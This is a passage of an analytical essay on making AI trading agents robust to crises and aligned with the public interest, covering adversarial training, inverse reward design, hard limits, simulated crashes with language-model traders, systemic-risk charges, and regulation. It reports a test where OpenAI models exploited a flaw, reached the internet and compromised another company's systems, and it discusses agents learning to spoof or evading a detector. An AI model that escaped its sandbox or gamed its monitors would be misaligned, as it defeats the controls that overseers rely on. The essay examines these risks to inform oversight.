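Other researchers have varied the game. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) describes 2021 work in which an adversary shifts the market maker's quotes. *Robust Market Making* (2025) lets the market maker decline to quote, which may protect its owner but takes liquidity away from everyone else. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) reports that an agent trained alongside an adversarially trained rival coped with an adversarial market it had not encountered before, and earned more there than in the ordinary one. The paper mentions that higher order flow may have offered more chances to trade, in which case the market was perhaps not very adverse.

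Yang and Xu (2026) ran the most demanding retest in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They added two features of real markets, orders that arrive in bursts and trades that move the price, and compared agents by their average result in the worst 10% of runs. Agents trained with Spooner and Savani's method beat agents trained in random markets in only 9 of 19 test markets.

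Yang and Xu attribute the failures mainly to bursts of orders, strong drift and unusual liquidity, but their results suggest a simpler explanation, that much of the outcome may have depended on an accidental bet on falling prices. Adversarial training won in all six markets with a rising price, in none of the five with a falling price, and in three of the eight without drift. The agents trained in random markets finished each run owing about 1.5 units of stock on average, compared with 0.5 for the others, so they gained more when prices fell. The retest also differs from the original because its adversary chose conditions once per run and controlled three features of the market, while random training varied six.

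Yang and Xu's version, which adds a memory of recent events and gives the adversary all six features, beat the older method in all 19 test markets and random training in 18. They did not give the same memory to an agent trained in random markets, so the memory alone might explain the gain. All 19 markets lie within the ranges that the designers chose for training.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, applied the idea to investment funds. Their adversary alters economic indicators such as interest rates, and a neural network generates a price history that might accompany them. They tested agents on nine funds from 2021 to 2024 and compared the full method with a simpler one in which an adversary disturbs the agent's data directly.

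| | Sterling fund: yearly return | Sterling fund: largest fall | Commodity fund: yearly return | Commodity fund: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 3.3% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 27.7% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.1% | 8.0% | 12.4% | 29.2% |
| Full method | 5.1% | 7.6% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

On the sterling fund, plain adversarial training improved safety but gave up almost all the return. On the commodity fund, it neither improved safety nor reduced the return. Xia and colleagues examined a metals fund more closely, where plain adversarial training avoided large losses but earned the least of the three methods. The full method did better on both measures, but the tests provide little evidence about crashes. Xia and colleagues refer to the Covid pandemic as an extreme event, but the volatile phase they examine is in 2022. The crash of March 2020 fell in the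 validation period, which developers use to choose between versions of an agent.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In the methods so far, the agent takes its written reward as final. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, and should take into account the situations the designer had in mind. The probability that some other reward, w, is the true one is proportional to

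prior(w) × exp(β × V(w)) / Z(w)

V(w) is the score that w gives to the behaviour the written reward produces in training. β measures how much the agent relies on the designer's skill, and Z(w) corrects for rewards that give high scores to everything. The written reward gets no preference over another reward that leads to the same behaviour in training.

In an earlier section, an owner was choosing between two such rewards for an agent that trades corporate bonds. One included a penalty for bonds that the agent could not sell within a day, and the other did not. The agent is now considering a bond that should earn £50,000 but may be impossible to sell for weeks. The purchase might be worth −£200,000 under the reward with the penalty and £50,000 under the one without it. An agent that gives weight to both rewards and plans for the one with the lower value declines the bond, even if its owner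 wrote only the reward without the penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot. Its designer had planned for dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the reward did not cover. A robot that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while one using the new method reliably avoided it in the simpler versions of the task. Both did worse when the software first sorted all terrain into the known types, because it classified some lava as the target. A trading agent that labels every day either "calm" or "volatile" could similarly fail to detect a day that resembles neither.

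Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. A trading agent that did the same would not buy cheap assets in a panic, when buyers are scarcest. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. If none of them accounts for lenders, the method cannot make the agent cautious about them. Planning for the worst reward also requires a reference point, such as doing nothing, which is usually safe for a robot but may not be for a fund with borrowed money.

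No published trading agent appears to use inverse reward design. A more modest check is possible when the owner can state the objective exactly. *Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) considers an owner who wants high wealth at the end of a period, with little uncertainty about the amount. Programmers often turn this into a reward that scores each step separately, which ignores how today's gain relates to later ones. For example, if losses today tend to come before better opportunities, later gains partly offset those losses and a larger position is acceptable.

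Tavakoli and colleagues developed an audit that separates this kind of fault from mistakes in learning. When they increased the data in their simulations from 128 to 8,192 samples per situation, the average distance from the correct decisions fell from 1.50 to 0.59 with the step-by-step reward and from 1.44 to 0.16 with a corrected reward. More data therefore could not make up for the faulty reward. When they applied a related correction to 432 months of American industry returns, the decisions matched the stated objective, but the investment results did not improve. Errors in estimating returns and risk can outweigh the benefit of a better reward. The audit also takes the stated objective as given, and their objective measures risk by variance, which is unreliable in a history without a crisis.

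### Limits outside the reward

A hard limit is a rule that separate software enforces regardless of the agent's reward. It might cap the agent's position, losses or trading speed. It applies however large the expected profit is, and it does not require an estimate of how often crises happen. Hall argues that trading algorithms need hard limits, human oversight and a kill switch because nobody can make neural networks fully predictable.

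Position limits and loss limits fail in different ways. A position limit applies before any loss occurs, but it restricts only what it measures, so a cap on shares would not stop an agent from selling options. A loss limit works well only if prices move gradually. When the Swiss franc rose by more than 40% within minutes, an agent with a 3% loss limit could have lost many times that before it found anyone to trade with.

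A stop-loss is a loss limit that sells a position once the price falls to a set level. If many owners use one, each sale can trigger the next. For example, ten funds might hold the same share, with stop-losses at falls of 3%, 4%, 5% and so on up to 12%. If each sale lowers the price by half a percentage point, a 3% fall triggers one sale and ends at 3.5%. If each sale lowers it by a full point, the same fall triggers all ten and ends at 13%. Hall cites this risk as a reason for concern about similar risk management across firms, and points to flash crashes in which high-frequency traders set off waves of selling.

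The alternative is to halt the agent and keep the position. That avoids the forced sale but leaves the owner exposed to further falls. It also works only if the owner can wait, which a fund with nervous lenders cannot do.

### Language-model traders in a simulated crash

Many published designs for language-model traders have no hard limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) rated 15 academic designs on whether they could foresee a crash, react to it, contain the loss and recover. None earned full marks on any of the four. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. One popular system, TradingAgents, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

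Seven of the designs came with public code, none of which enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's code lacked the risk agent and stop-loss described in its paper, so the paper would have falsely reassured a buyer. These systems are research prototypes that do not send orders to a broker, and a firm could add its own limits before using them. American and European rules already require similar controls for conventional algorithmic trading.

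To find out what the missing limits might cost, Wang and Saxena first asked three models to trade a 300-share position in 108 market situations. Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of the cases where the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and its position was losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just bought the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

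The researchers then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market where their sales moved the price. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100. In one scenario, an outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes. In the other, a larger and faster sale produced a crash about the size of the one in 2010.

| Deepest fall in price | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
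|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with position and loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents with an automatic freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The position and loss limits capped each agent at 300 shares and halted it after a 3% loss. The freeze stopped new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. It also stopped agents in some quiet hours, averaging 0.6 times an hour with DeepSeek and 2.4 times with Gemini. Raising the threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still gave nearly full protection when combined with the other limits.

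When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss that sold at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. These runs also included shocks from false news. The freeze did not prevent the collapse in the 2010-sized crash, because stop-loss sales bypassed it. The 2010-sized crash also deepened, to 35.9%, when DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes.

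In one test, adding a sentence to the written objective had a large effect. The sentence gave each agent one of five investing styles, such as value investor, retiree or momentum trader (a trend follower). Luna agents had never made a crash worse when they all had the same neutral prompt, but 400 of them with a mixture of styles deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 12.7%, because the momentum traders sold as prices fell.

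The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Each agent's behavior was based on nine answers per situation, and when the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the moderate sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The agents also sold whole positions in single orders. With 400 DeepSeek agents, this deepened the 2010-sized crash to 17.3%, compared with 11.2% when they split each sale into four orders.

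The simulation also favours halting over selling, because the investors have no loans and the price always returns to the true value. Wang and Saxena tested a lasting 8% fall in true value, and investors still did better when the limits stopped their agents from selling too far below the true value. They did not test investors with borrowed money, whose lenders might sell the shares anyway.

Other stress tests of language-model traders are narrower. Wang and Saxena cite one in which shared prompts made agents' actions more alike, and another that disturbed four components of two kinds of trading agent in back-tests.

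### Replayed and generated crises

Replaying market data from 2008 or March 2020 is easy and can expose an agent that would have failed in a known crisis. But the replayed prices do not respond to the agent's trades, and a language model may have learned the outcome from its training data.

Generated data can provide crises that never happened, but it is hard to judge whether they are realistic. Xia and colleagues checked their generator by comparing correlations in its data with those in real history. For correlations between prices and economic indicators, the average difference was 0.25 to 0.28, compared with 0.31 to 0.46 for older generators. This test is sensible for ordinary markets, but in a crisis correlations depart from their history, as they did for LTCM in 1998. A generator that produced a realistic crisis could therefore score worse.

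Hall wants firms to build stress scenarios adversarially, because a neural network may not respond smoothly. An agent that copes with falls of 10% and 20% might still fail at 15%. He also wants firms to test agents in simulated markets for hidden tendencies, such as amplifying shocks. A firm could gradually make the simulated market less stable and check whether the agent trades more aggressively and earns more. Hall says these tests need repeating, because an agent that keeps learning can forget what it learned or change in response to other agents.

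### Starting from ruin

A reverse stress test starts with the owner's ruin and searches for events that could cause it. The tester looks for

the mildest scenario s for which loss(s) ≥ the owner's capital

The fund in the first section had £10 million of its own and £40 million of loans, all invested in bonds. If nobody forces it to sell, the bonds have to fall by 20% to wipe it out. But if the lenders withdraw their loans once the bonds are worth more than eight times the fund's own money, a fall of 8.6% is enough to make them withdraw. The bonds are then worth £45.7 million, of which £5.7 million is the fund's own money. If the fund has to sell all the bonds at once and gets 12.5% less than the market price, it has nothing left after repaying the loans.

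The tester can now ask what would make the lenders withdraw and buyers disappear at the same time. One possible cause is that other funds hold the same bonds and borrow from the same lenders. LTCM's stress tests started from imagined shocks. If they had started from the fund's own failure, LTCM might have asked sooner who else held its trades.

With a learning agent, nobody can solve for the breaking point by hand, so a program has to search for it. Spooner and Savani's adversary did a simple version of this search when it found that the market maker was vulnerable to price moves against its inventory. Somebody still has to define "mild", which again requires a view of how likely different events are. The program can also vary only what the simulator contains, so it will never find a crisis that starts with lenders if the simulator has none.

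### Do imagined crises just replace one error with another?

A sceptic could say that all these methods replace a reward that ignores crises with one that reflects the crises the designer imagined. The market-making experiments partly support this, because training against an adversary that controlled the wrong feature of the market produced an agent no better than one trained without an adversary.

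Leaving crises out of training is also a guess. An agent trained only on calm data behaves as if the chance of a crisis were zero, which is wrong, and nobody had to state or defend that assumption. An invented scenario is at least explicit, so other people can challenge it. It can also teach the agent something useful even if its details are wrong. No real market moves the price against one market maker at every step, but training against an adversary that did so led the agent to hold less inventory, which helps in many kinds of market stress.

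The objection is therefore strongest against methods that need precise inputs, such as the probability assigned to an invented crash when calculating CVaR. It is weaker against simple limits on leverage and position size.

### The cost in ordinary years

The strategy in an earlier example gained 5% in a normal year and lost 40% in a crisis year. Suppose a position limit reduces the gain to 4% and the loss to 15%.

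| Chance of a crisis each year | Average return without the limit | Average return with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (one year in 43) | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 3.8% (one year in 26) | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14% | −1.3% | 1.3% |

The limit pays for itself on average only if crises come more often than once in 26 years, and 20 calm years are consistent with all three rows. An owner might want the limit even at the lowest crisis rate, because a 40% loss could lead lenders to intervene and end the business. But at that rate there is a 62% chance that the limit will cost one percentage point a year for 20 years without ever being useful, while a rival without one appears to trade better.

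## Aligning trading objectives with the public interest

An agent built using every method in the previous section may still harm other people, because those methods count only the owner's losses. An objective that also served the public would require a stated public goal, a way to measure the agent's effect on it, data to judge that effect before the agent trades, and a reason for the owner to accept a lower profit. All of these are hard to supply for a crisis, so regulators rely mostly on rules for firms and safeguards around markets.

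### Stable, liquid and informative markets

Regulators want markets to be stable, liquid and informative. These goals often go together. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, for example, colluding agents made prices less informative and markets less liquid.

But the goals can also conflict. Suppose a share is worth either £90 or £110, with equal chances. A proportion α of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. Someone who wants to buy is then more likely than not to have good news, so a market maker who expects to break even charges buyers

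£100 + £10 × α

and, by the same reasoning, pays sellers £100 − £10 × α. If one trader in ten is informed, the gap between the two prices is £2, and a purchase raises the market maker's estimate of the value by £1. If three in ten are informed, the gap is £6 and a purchase raises the estimate by £3. More informed trading makes each trade more informative but also makes trading more expensive for everyone else. An agent rewarded for both goals would need to know how much liquidity a more accurate price is worth.

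Stability can also conflict with informative prices. If bad news reduces a bank's true value by a third, an informative price falls by a third at once, and leveraged holders may have to sell. An agent rewarded for low volatility might slow the fall by buying, and anyone else who bought before the price finished falling would pay too much. The Swiss central bank's floor kept the franc steady against the euro for more than three years, but it hid what the franc would be worth without it.

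Hall describes a related conflict between efficiency and resilience, which he takes from the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. An ecosystem needs reserves or spare capacity to absorb shocks, and ecosystems tend to cluster around a balance between efficiency and resilience. In a market, capable agents compete away the easy profits, and firms then need more leverage to earn the same return. Prices may become more accurate while the firms that keep them accurate become more fragile. Hall doubts that AI will remove this trade-off. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, expects AI to make it worse.

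Someone would therefore have to decide how much weight to give each goal, and those weights may change in a crisis. One morning in 2022, for example, the London Metal Exchange put stability ahead of its traders' contracts, which it would not have done on an ordinary day.

### Markets that serve the real economy

In *AI Alignment, Real Efficiency, and Financial Markets* (2026), Columbia law professor Gabriel Rauterberg wants regulators to define "real efficiency", meaning how well finance helps the economy use its real resources. He lists finance's social functions as spreading risk, providing liquidity, setting accurate prices and directing capital to good uses. He thinks regulation relies too much on indirect proxies for harm and benefit, and that AI will push regulators to state directly what they are trying to achieve.

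This changes which trades count as useful. Rauterberg draws on *Real Anomalies*, in which the economists Jules van Binsbergen and Christian Opp modelled how mispriced shares distort companies' investment. They found that the size of a mispricing is a poor guide to the damage it does, because how long the mispricing lasts and how much capital it affects also matter.

A reward based on profit treats two agents alike if each earns £1 million, however much their trades help the real economy. Suppose one agent trades on an announcement a thousandth of a second before its rivals, when the price would have been right a moment later anyway. The other buys shares in a company that has been undervalued for three years and has put off building a factory because raising money was too expensive. The second agent may have done some good for the real economy and the first almost none.

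Real efficiency states the public goal better than a list of market qualities does, but it is much harder to measure. A resulting investment, such as a new factory, may take years to appear, and nobody could say how much of it was due to one agent's trades. Rauterberg offers a proof of concept in which a machine-learning program identifies "high-elasticity" firms, presumably those whose behaviour responds most to the cost of capital. That might help a long-term investor decide where money would do the most good, but it does not provide a reward for an agent that trades every few seconds or address crises.

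### Charging an agent for the harm it does

The standard economic remedy for an externality is to charge for it. In a trading agent's reward, this would look like

reward = owner's profit − k × agent's contribution to system-wide loss

where the loss excludes the owner's own, which profit already counts. With k = 1, the agent treats a pound lost by someone else like a pound lost by its owner.

Suppose a leveraged position earns £1 million a year, but in a crisis would force a sale that costs other people £60 million. If a crisis comes one year in 43, the expected harm is about £1.4 million a year, and the agent rejects the position. If the designer assumes one year in 100, the expected harm is only £0.6 million a year, and the agent accepts the position.

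The agent's contribution is even harder to estimate than the crisis rate. Economists have developed measures for banks that might serve as a starting point. One of the best known is marginal expected shortfall (MES), which Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) set out in *Measuring Systemic Risk*:

MES of firm i = average loss of firm i on the worst 5% of days for the whole market

If the losses are in pounds, the MES figures of all firms add up to the system's average loss on those days, so a regulator can divide the whole loss among firms. Another measure, Tobias Adrian and Brunnermeier's CoVaR, compares the financial system's value at risk when a firm is in distress with its value at risk when that firm is in its normal state.

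A bank's own loss is a reasonable guide to the harm it does, because a bank that runs short of capital stops lending. For traders, MES can point in the wrong direction. Consider a market with three of them:

| Trader | Average result on the market's worst days | Charge at 10% of MES |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraged fund that has to sell | −£6 million | £0.6 million |
| Market maker that buys from the fund | −£3 million | £0.3 million |
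| Agent that sells early and starts the rush | +£2 million | −£0.2 million |

The market maker pays a charge for supplying liquidity when others need it most, and the agent that started the rush receives a subsidy. An agent like Hall's Flo, which profits from instability, would do very well under this scheme. CoVaR does not solve the problem, because it measures how closely a firm's distress is associated with the system's losses, whatever the cause.

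### Poor estimates and easy gaming

Like CVaR, MES is hard to estimate for a crisis because the data contain few extreme days. In a calm year, the market may have fallen by only 1% or 2% on its worst days. Frequent retraining makes the shortage of data worse. If an owner retrains an agent every month, each version has a record of about 21 trading days, so the worst 5% is a single day.

An agent can minimise its measured MES without becoming safer. It might hold assets whose prices update late, so that its losses appear the day after the market falls. It might also sell insurance that pays out only in a crash deeper than any in the sample. Both strategies reduce the charge but leave the harm in a crisis unchanged or increase it.

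The regulator can measure an agent's contribution more directly by simulating the market with and without the agent and taking the difference in everyone else's losses. The regulator would correctly blame the agent that started the rush, but this method works badly when many agents act together. Suppose a crash happens whenever at least five of ten funds sell. If all ten sell, removing any one makes no difference, so each fund's contribution is zero. If exactly five sell, removing any one of them prevents the crash, so each is blamed for all of it.

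The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging a fund's effect over every order in which the funds could have joined the selling. Each of the ten sellers then gets a tenth of the blame. But the answer still depends on whether the simulated crisis resembles a real one.

### What the agent can observe and learn

Even a perfect measure would help only if the agent could estimate the effect of its trades in advance. That requires knowing how much other traders hold and owe. LTCM and the funds of August 2007 did not know this. Supervisors collect some of this information, but if they shared it with every trading agent, some agents would use it to sell ahead of a fund in trouble.

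A supervisor could instead publish a charge for each asset and raise it as leveraged traders accumulate the asset. Agents would then need to know only the charge, not the positions it is based on. But everyone would see from a sudden increase that the trade was crowded, which could start the rush to exit that the charge was meant to prevent. A charge that changed slowly would be safer, but it might work only before a crisis.

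An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Brunnermeier imagines a system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns during decades of falling interest rates. Holding long-dated bonds was the best policy in that period, so the system may simply learn to hold them. When rates rise, it competently pursues that goal even though doing so no longer increases its reward. Computer scientists call this inner misalignment, while outer misalignment means that the reward itself is wrong. A charge for systemic harm can fail in either way. If the charge was close to zero throughout training, it would have had little or no effect on what the agent learned.

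### Why an owner would accept less profit

An owner who cares about the public still has to compete with owners who do not. Suppose ten firms each hold the £1 million position described above and share the crisis losses equally. Each position causes expected losses of £1.4 million a year, but its owner bears only £0.14 million of that. Each firm would be £0.4 million a year better off if all ten gave up their positions, but a firm that did so alone would be £0.86 million a year worse off.

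Hall points out that investors move their capital to whoever performs best. In a long calm period, the firm that gives more weight to the public interest therefore loses investors as well as profit. A public objective would probably last only if it applied to all competitors, which requires a regulator or an exchange to impose it.

### Training on the rule book

Hall suggests that a regulator or exchange could require trading agents to learn its rule book. He bases this on a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a language model to follow a written "constitution". The model criticised its own answers using the constitution, and training then favoured answers that fit it. Anthropic claimed that the method made the model less harmful for a given level of helpfulness.

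Hall is cautiously optimistic but unsure whether regulators need to require this, because managers must already ensure that their algorithms comply. He expects each firm to need its own version. Firms would have to update the training whenever the agent's behaviour departed from what the regulator intended, and repeat it so that the agent did not forget the rules.

One advantage of a rule book is that public authorities have already written it, and following it does not require estimating how often crises happen. But it mainly covers conduct that regulators have thought to prohibit. Selling bonds quickly in a panic is usually legal, even when it badly hurts others. The method is also designed for software that can read, which a simple reinforcement-learning trader cannot do.

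David Byrd (2022) tested an approach for that kind of trader in *Learning Not to Spoof*. He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market and trained another program to recognise its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with an agent that learned by trial and error to maximise profit, and this agent learned to spoof by itself. Finally, he used the recogniser to adjust the agent's reward to discourage behaviour that looked like spoofing. The agent avoided spoofing and remained profitable, although spoofing would have earned it more.

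This is the best evidence that a public objective can work as part of a trading agent's reward. The recogniser learned to identify spoofing from examples, so Byrd did not have to define it in a formula. Relying on examples limits the method, because an agent rewarded for avoiding a recogniser might learn a form of manipulation that the recogniser misses. This is Hall's worry about agents that aim only to avoid getting caught. Nobody has enough examples of agents making a crisis worse to train a recogniser for that, either.

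### Changing what the owner pays

Regulators can change the owner's incentives instead of the agent's objective, for example by making the owner pay for damage afterwards. This is a much weaker deterrent when the owner has too little capital to cover the damage. Suppose the fund that could cause a £60 million loss has only £10 million of capital. With one crisis in 43 years, its expected payment is at most £0.23 million a year. The position earns £1 million a year, so the fund keeps it. A court would also have to decide which of many sellers caused the loss.

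A tax on trading collects the money in advance, but a flat tax falls on market makers who buy during a panic as well as on the sellers. A uniform fee has the same weakness in Aldridge's model. Traders can also avoid a tax by trading abroad. After Sweden doubled its tax on share trading in 1986, much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London.

Capital and liquidity requirements avoid some of these problems. A firm with more of its own money, or more spare cash, can absorb a larger loss before it has to sell, and the regulator does not have to prove who caused a crisis. Some evidence for this approach comes from spring 2026, when hedge funds' gilt sales amplified price movements but the market kept working. The Bank of England says this was partly because money market funds, and the funds that pension schemes use to match their liabilities, had become more resilient in recent years.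 That improvement did not require anyone to rewrite a trading objective. The evidence is limited, however, because the Bank is judging a policy it supported and the selling was much slower than in 2022.

Such requirements reduce profits in calm years, and a regulator has to choose their size without knowing how severe the next crisis will be. They also encourage firms to move risk to companies the rules don't cover.

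### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses a whole market after a large price movement, whatever the traders' objectives are. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. A fall of 13% does the same, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. These pauses occurred four times in March 2020. They are meant to give buyers time to respond, which may be why a pause of only five seconds helped end the fall in the E-mini in 2010.

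A pause can also deepen a fall if traders rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced rules that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the system. The limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. Prices might have fallen on those days anyway, so the case does not show that circuit breakers generally cause panics.

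A kill switch cancels the orders of only one algorithm or firm and stops it from sending more. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) suggested research into extending this idea to the whole market, with guardrails that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. She presented both as questions to investigate, not as proposals for new rules.

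Brunnermeier calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" in a market where AI agents understand people better than people understand the agents. His slides connect the problem with dependence on AI. If agents supply most of the liquidity, switching them off removes that liquidity at the worst time. He therefore favours dividing markets into segments, so that human traders remain available as a fallback. The Swiss franc episode gives this idea some support, because people supplied most of the liquidity after the central bank's announcement. But keeping enough human traders in business for such a rare event would be expensive, and people who seldom trade might not be much help in a crisis.

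A selective switch also requires someone to know which orders come from the faulty agents. European transaction reports should help, because they already identify the algorithm responsible for a trade. Tracing orders is harder when agents act for consumers. Business Quarter notes that firms will have to establish which system began a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

The agent must also have no access to the switch. Brunnermeier describes a test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw, gained access to the internet and compromised part of another company's systems while looking for answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which did not involve trading. The incident is a reason to keep controls separate from the agent, but it does not show that a trading agent would try to disable them.

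### Trading law in late 2026

The law already combines duties on firms with powers to stop trading. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, requires firms to test their trading algorithms, limit the orders the algorithms can send, and be able to cancel all those orders at once. British law has the same origin and remains similar. In the United States, an SEC rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders against limits on credit and size. The SEC enforced this rule against Knight Capital in 2013. The CFTC, which regulates futures, dropped a more prescriptive proposal in 2020 and leaves much of the detail to exchanges.

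| | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on algorithms | Firms must test them, limit their orders and be able to cancel everything | Brokers must apply limits before share orders reach an exchange |
| Stopping the market | Exchanges must be able to pause trading | Pauses at fixed falls in share prices |
| Civil rules on manipulation | A misleading effect can be enough | Usually require intent or recklessness |
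| Criminal offences | Generally require intent | Generally require intent |

European firms must also prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. This duty is the closest the law comes to giving a trading agent a public objective, but it only limits the firm's conduct and does not require the agent to give any weight to other people's losses.

European law also requires firms that use algorithms to make markets on an exchange to agree to quote prices regularly. This duty does not apply in exceptional circumstances, which include extreme volatility across most of the market. It therefore secures liquidity in ordinary trading and in moderate stress, but market makers may still leave in a crisis, when liquidity matters most. A stricter duty might not help, because it could bankrupt market makers or discourage them from signing up.

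The EU's separate AI Act gives limited protection here because its list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not trading. Breeden notes that current frameworks were not written for autonomous agents. She also considers it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does, so firms may need new ways to assign responsibility.

### Intent when software decides

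Under American law, spoofing requires placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. At Michael Coscia's trial, prosecutors proved this intention partly because his programmer testified that the large orders were supposed to work like a decoy. A firm whose agent learns to spoof by trial and error may never have discussed such a plan with a programmer.

Rauterberg expects this to put pressure on securities law, which usually requires both a state of mind and a manipulative act. An advanced algorithm might have a manipulative effect without clearly involving either. He also asks whether this is a real problem, and existing law provides part of an answer, since an owner who sees an agent spoofing and leaves it running could be reckless or even intend the result. Hall goes further, arguing that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever goes wrong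 because of the difference, and cannot excuse it by pointing to a simplified explanation of how the model works.

The European and British civil rules are easier to apply to software because placing orders can count as manipulation, whatever the trader intended, if it gives or is likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price. A firm can defend some conduct by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A firm that cannot explain why its agent placed an order may struggle to use this defence.

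Market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change, and some of these orders will mislead someone by accident. If regulators judged manipulation by its effects and counted every such case, market makers would quote less. Requiring proof of intent protects market makers but makes it harder to punish manipulation that a trading agent has learned.

Neither approach deals well with harm that many agents cause together. The colluding programs in the simulations had no agreement that could be prosecuted under competition law, and a fund that sells because its risk limit requires it to is not manipulating the market.

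### Profit within the rules

There is a good case for leaving public goals out of trading agents. Profit is easy to measure, and an owner can tell when an agent fails to earn it. A pension fund whose agent gives up returns to steady the market is making public policy with its members' money, using a value of k set by an unelected programmer. Self-interested trading also does much of what the public wants. On this view, the government should write good rules and let agents seek profit within them.

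Public objectives could also cause harm. An agent rewarded for stable prices might learn to manipulate them. If every agent had the same instruction to buy when prices fell, they could all prop up an overvalued asset and then run out of money at the same time. Other traders could also easily exploit such agents by selling to them at inflated prices.

The main objection to relying on rules, made by Danielsson and Uthemann, is that no rule book is complete. An agent that seeks profit will find the gaps, which are largest in a crisis. Brunnermeier adds that firms with AI can change faster than their regulators. He fears that agents could create situations that force the central bank to rescue them, and that the bank would not recognise this until too late.

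Yet Brunnermeier's own remedy is mostly to adopt simple, blunt rules. He argues that authorities will lose if they keep fine-tuning their rules against opponents who understand more than they do. A cap on leverage, for example, limits the damage from a crisis that nobody predicted and leaves agents fewer details to exploit. He also wants authorities to influence the reward functions of the large AI models that agents depend on, because he thinks alignment must ultimately come from within. He does not say how a reward could represent the public interest without the measurement problems described above.

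His scenario is speculative, as he acknowledges, and he expects AI's benefits to outweigh its risks. The journalist Ann Saphir described the paper as philosophical and mostly free of equations. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier*, asked whether AI would make markets fundamentally different, given how complicated people and the world already are. He also doubted that different AI models would all act alike, and showed that three chatbots rewrote "Mary had a little lamb" in different ways, though this is weak evidence about how they would trade. Ross and colleagues found that about half of the variation they measured in language models' trading decisions was common to all the models.

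Gaps in the rules are therefore a better reason for simple limits and large reserves than for asking each agent to judge the public good during a crisis. Adding a term for the public interest to the agent's reward is more promising for conduct such as spoofing, because regulators can supply examples and the agent can learn from them on ordinary days.

### What the authorities are doing

The Bank of England's view has changed over the past year. On 15 October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets, and that part of its job was to ask "are we wrong?" The journalist Les Commons reported that he mentioned herding and closer links between important markets, such as gilts, as possible future risks. If the Bank became concerned, it would normally speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators.

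The Treasury Committee later criticised the Bank for taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this criticism in a letter published in April, according to Andy Bruce (2026) in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Breeden wrote that it was working with other countries on tests of how AI agents might trade, with a focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off.

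In her June speech, Breeden said that authorities had to be able to observe and contain what firms' models did together, in addition to asking whether firms could use them well. She warned that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drifted away from their original goals or from public policy. These two kinds of drift closely resemble the owner gap and the public gap.

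Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee called for safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority and independence. The committee also identified unresolved questions about who is liable, and who should compensate customers, when an automated transaction goes wrong. The Bank has contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. These cover management oversight, testing and incident handling, which are mainly internal matters for each firm.

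EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November about traders who rely on a small group of AI models with overlapping training data. He also warned that agents could move deposits faster than banks could respond.

The research behind the Bank's herding tests is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with fixed-rule managers. They want to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS summary, they will also examine how agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour.

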